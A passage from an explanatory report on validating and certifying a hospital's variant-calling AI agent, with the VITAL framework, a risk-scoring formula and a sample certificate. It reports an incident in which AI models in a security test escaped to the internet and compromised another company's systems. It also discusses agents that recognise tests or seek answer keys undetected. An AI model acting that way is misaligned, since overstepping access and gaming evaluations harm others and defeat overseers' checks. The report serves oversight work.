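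The review covered 113 sources, 72 of them journal or conference papers, and included interviews with 18 experts in early 2026. Of the sources, 98 discussed models that change or drift over time, but only five discussed the limits of an agent's autonomy and the points at which a person must approve its actions. The review also compared the existing rules and found that they cover intended use, data quality and change control fairly well, but are weaker on which tools an agent may use and how to reconstruct what it did.

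VITAL has four layers:

| Layer | What an organisation does | Example for the hospital's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Defines the use, the permitted data and the prohibited actions, then scores the risk | It may judge doubtful variants but not send a report |
| Establish | Puts eight kinds of control in place, such as tool permissions, logging and supplier management | It can read the sequencing files but not alter them |
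| Validate | Tests planning, tool use, information retrieval, coordination between agents and interaction with people | Does each sub-agent receive the right position in the genome? |
| Document | Collects ten kinds of evidence, such as test results, monitoring plans and conditions for revalidation | An inspector can trace each approval to the tests behind it |

The main change from ordinary software validation is in the third layer, where testers judge the run as well as the output. The agent's steps can vary between runs, but they must be acceptable. If the hospital's agent correctly accepted a mutation without comparing the tumour with healthy tissue, it would pass a test of the output but fail a test of the run. Burugupalli and colleagues give the example of an agent that ranks hospitals for a clinical trial. One component reads the trial's requirements correctly and another finds accurate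 data on past recruitment. But if the information passed between them omits the hospitals' current capacity, the ranking may look sensible and still be misleading.

The Frame layer uses a score to decide how much evidence an agent needs:

R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

A measures autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. An agent that only retrieves information scores 1, one that applies fixed rules scores 4 and one that makes recommendations scores 5. An agent that plans and carries out steps towards a goal scores 8, and one that updates its own decision rules scores 10. The other three numbers are multipliers:

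| Multiplier | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Easy to reverse | Partly reversible | Difficult to reverse | Not used |
| Transparency | Transparent | Partly explainable | Hard to understand or contest | Not used |
| Patient impact | None plausible | Indirect | Affects eligibility | Direct care or a safety-critical action |

A score below 5 is low risk, 5 to below 10 is moderate, 10 to below 20 is high, 20 to below 35 is very high, and above 35 is critical. A separate rule sets a minimum category for uses that affect patients. A patient multiplier of 1.5 makes the risk at least high, and a multiplier of 3 makes it at least very high, or critical if the agent's autonomy score is also 7 or more.

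One published example is an AstraZeneca system that studies how common diseases are and how doctors treat them. A planning agent divides a research question among components that select patients' records, run statistics and write a report. People approve the question, the definition of the patient group, the plan and the report. It scores 8 for autonomy. Its results are easy to reject and rerun, its steps are visible and its effect on patients is indirect:

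8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, or high risk

The hospital's agent also plans and carries out an analysis, so it scores 8. If specialists can correct its verdicts before a report goes out, and its run records are complete, two of the multipliers are 1. Its verdicts guide treatment, so the patient multiplier is 3:

8 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 24, or very high risk

The patient rule raises this to critical. The rule also affects the category more than the arithmetic does if the hospital limits the agent to recommending a verdict. The agent then scores 5 × 3 = 15, or high risk, and the rule raises it to very high. An ordinary pipeline with fixed rules scores 4 × 3 = 12 and ends up in the same category.

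The hospital can't lower the autonomy score just by asking a specialist to sign each report. Burugupalli and colleagues score risk before considering such controls, and they count what an agent could do if its controls failed as well as what it is meant to do. They cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models, during an internal security test, exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If the hospital's agent has a password that would let it send reports, the hospital should score it as an agent that can send them.

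The numbers themselves have little evidence behind them. Burugupalli and colleagues describe the multipliers as illustrative and tried the score with smaller ones. Three of their four examples moved down a category:

| Use | Published score | Score with smaller multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Studying diseases and treatments | 10.0, high | 8.8, moderate |
| Choosing trial sites | 6.9, moderate | 6.1, moderate |
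| Rescuing slow recruitment | 11.7, high | 8.0, moderate |
| Comparing trial designs | 30.4, very high | 17.6, high |

Two assessors might also choose different multipliers. If one thought the disease study had no plausible effect on patients, the score would fall from 10 to 8 and the category from high to moderate. Nobody has yet tested how often assessors agree. Burugupalli and colleagues plan to measure this over 12 to 18 months, with three to five agents at AstraZeneca, IQVIA and possibly other organisations. Their four examples show how to fill in the framework but don't show that it catches failures, and only two describe existing systems. The score would also need new thresholds outside drug development, so the hospital's "critical" rating is only a rough guide.

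VITAL is still useful for deciding whether a laboratory can rely on somebody else's tests. The Coalition for Health AI, an American group, has published a framework for testing healthcare agents, and a hospital might receive results from such tests along with an agent. Burugupalli and colleagues would accept that evidence only under four conditions:

- The tested use resembles the new one.
- The model, tools and permissions match.
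- Nothing relevant has changed since the test.
- The evidence supports a specific claim about the agent.

If the 50 hospitals ran identical configurations on similar samples, they could share much of their validation work.

### A sample certificate

A certificate for the hospital's agent could combine these approaches and apply to one version of the agent, in one laboratory, for one use. The laboratory's accreditation body would be well placed to issue it because it already inspects the staff and records around the agent. DAkkS's *Flexible scopes* describes a suitable layout, in which an annex to the accreditation certificate states the limits of a flexible scope and refers to a detailed list of methods that the laboratory keeps.

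The test results in this sample are invented.

| Line | Entry for the hospital's agent | Where the line comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Judges doubtful single-letter variants in fresh biopsies, with a VAF of 5–10% and a depth of at least 200. A specialist signs every report. | FDA device rules; CLIA's reportable range |
| Locked parts | Model, instructions, tools, databases and computing environment, each listed by version. No internet access. | AMP/CAP pipeline guideline |
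| Memory | Read-only in clinical use. The contents carry a version number. | No direct precedent |
| Accuracy | Accepted 297 of 300 real mutations (95% confidence: at least 97.4%). Rejected 294 of 300 artefacts (at least 96.1%). | CLIA; AMP/CAP guidelines |
| Consistency | Gave the same verdict on all five runs for 59 of 59 variants (95% confidence: at least 95% of similar variants). | CLIA's precision requirement, adapted |
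| New steps | The agent may write a script during a run. Staff must test it before they release a verdict that depends on it. | No direct precedent |
| Allowed changes | Monthly database updates that pass the regression tests. One new version a year, if it passes on fresh cases. | FDA change control plans; flexible scope |
| Monitoring | Two disguised test cases a week, random checks of real verdicts and outside samples at least twice a year. | CLIA proficiency testing and competency assessment |
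| Expiry | After 12 months, or as soon as a locked part changes in a way that the certificate doesn't allow. | CLIA competency assessment; AMP/CAP guideline |
| Withdrawal for errors | Six or more wrong verdicts in a year's 104 disguised cases, or any report based on the wrong reference genome. | VITAL's conditions for reopening a decision; the limits are new |
| Withdrawal for test recognition | Evidence that the agent looked for an answer key or treated a test case differently. | No precedent |
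| Shared faults | Suspension if another hospital finds a serious fault in the same model. | FDA recalls, for devices only |

The limit of six errors is a compromise between false alarms and missed increases in the error rate. An agent with a true error rate of 2% would exceed it by chance in about 2% of years. The disguised cases would reveal a rise to 10% within the year about 95% of the time. The hospital would want a faster warning of a change that large, so the certificate also calls for random checks of real verdicts.

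The disguised cases have a precedent in CLIA's list of competency procedures, which includes blind samples. The condition on test recognition is new, because a conventional instrument can't search for an answer key. The issuer would need to read run records to enforce this condition, but an agent could recognise a test without the record showing it.

The line on new steps is the weakest, because testing one script in one afternoon is much less than a full validation. A cautious issuer could remove the agent's permission to write scripts, but the agent would then miss some real mutations.

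The line on shared faults depends on somebody outside the hospital. A company can recall a device because it knows its customers, but no one necessarily knows which hospitals have built agents on the same publicly available model. The issuer would have to keep a register of the models used by the agents it certifies, and accreditation bodies would have to share their registers. Otherwise, a hospital that found its agent misjudging variants near repetitive DNA could correct its own reports while other hospitals kept making the same mistake.
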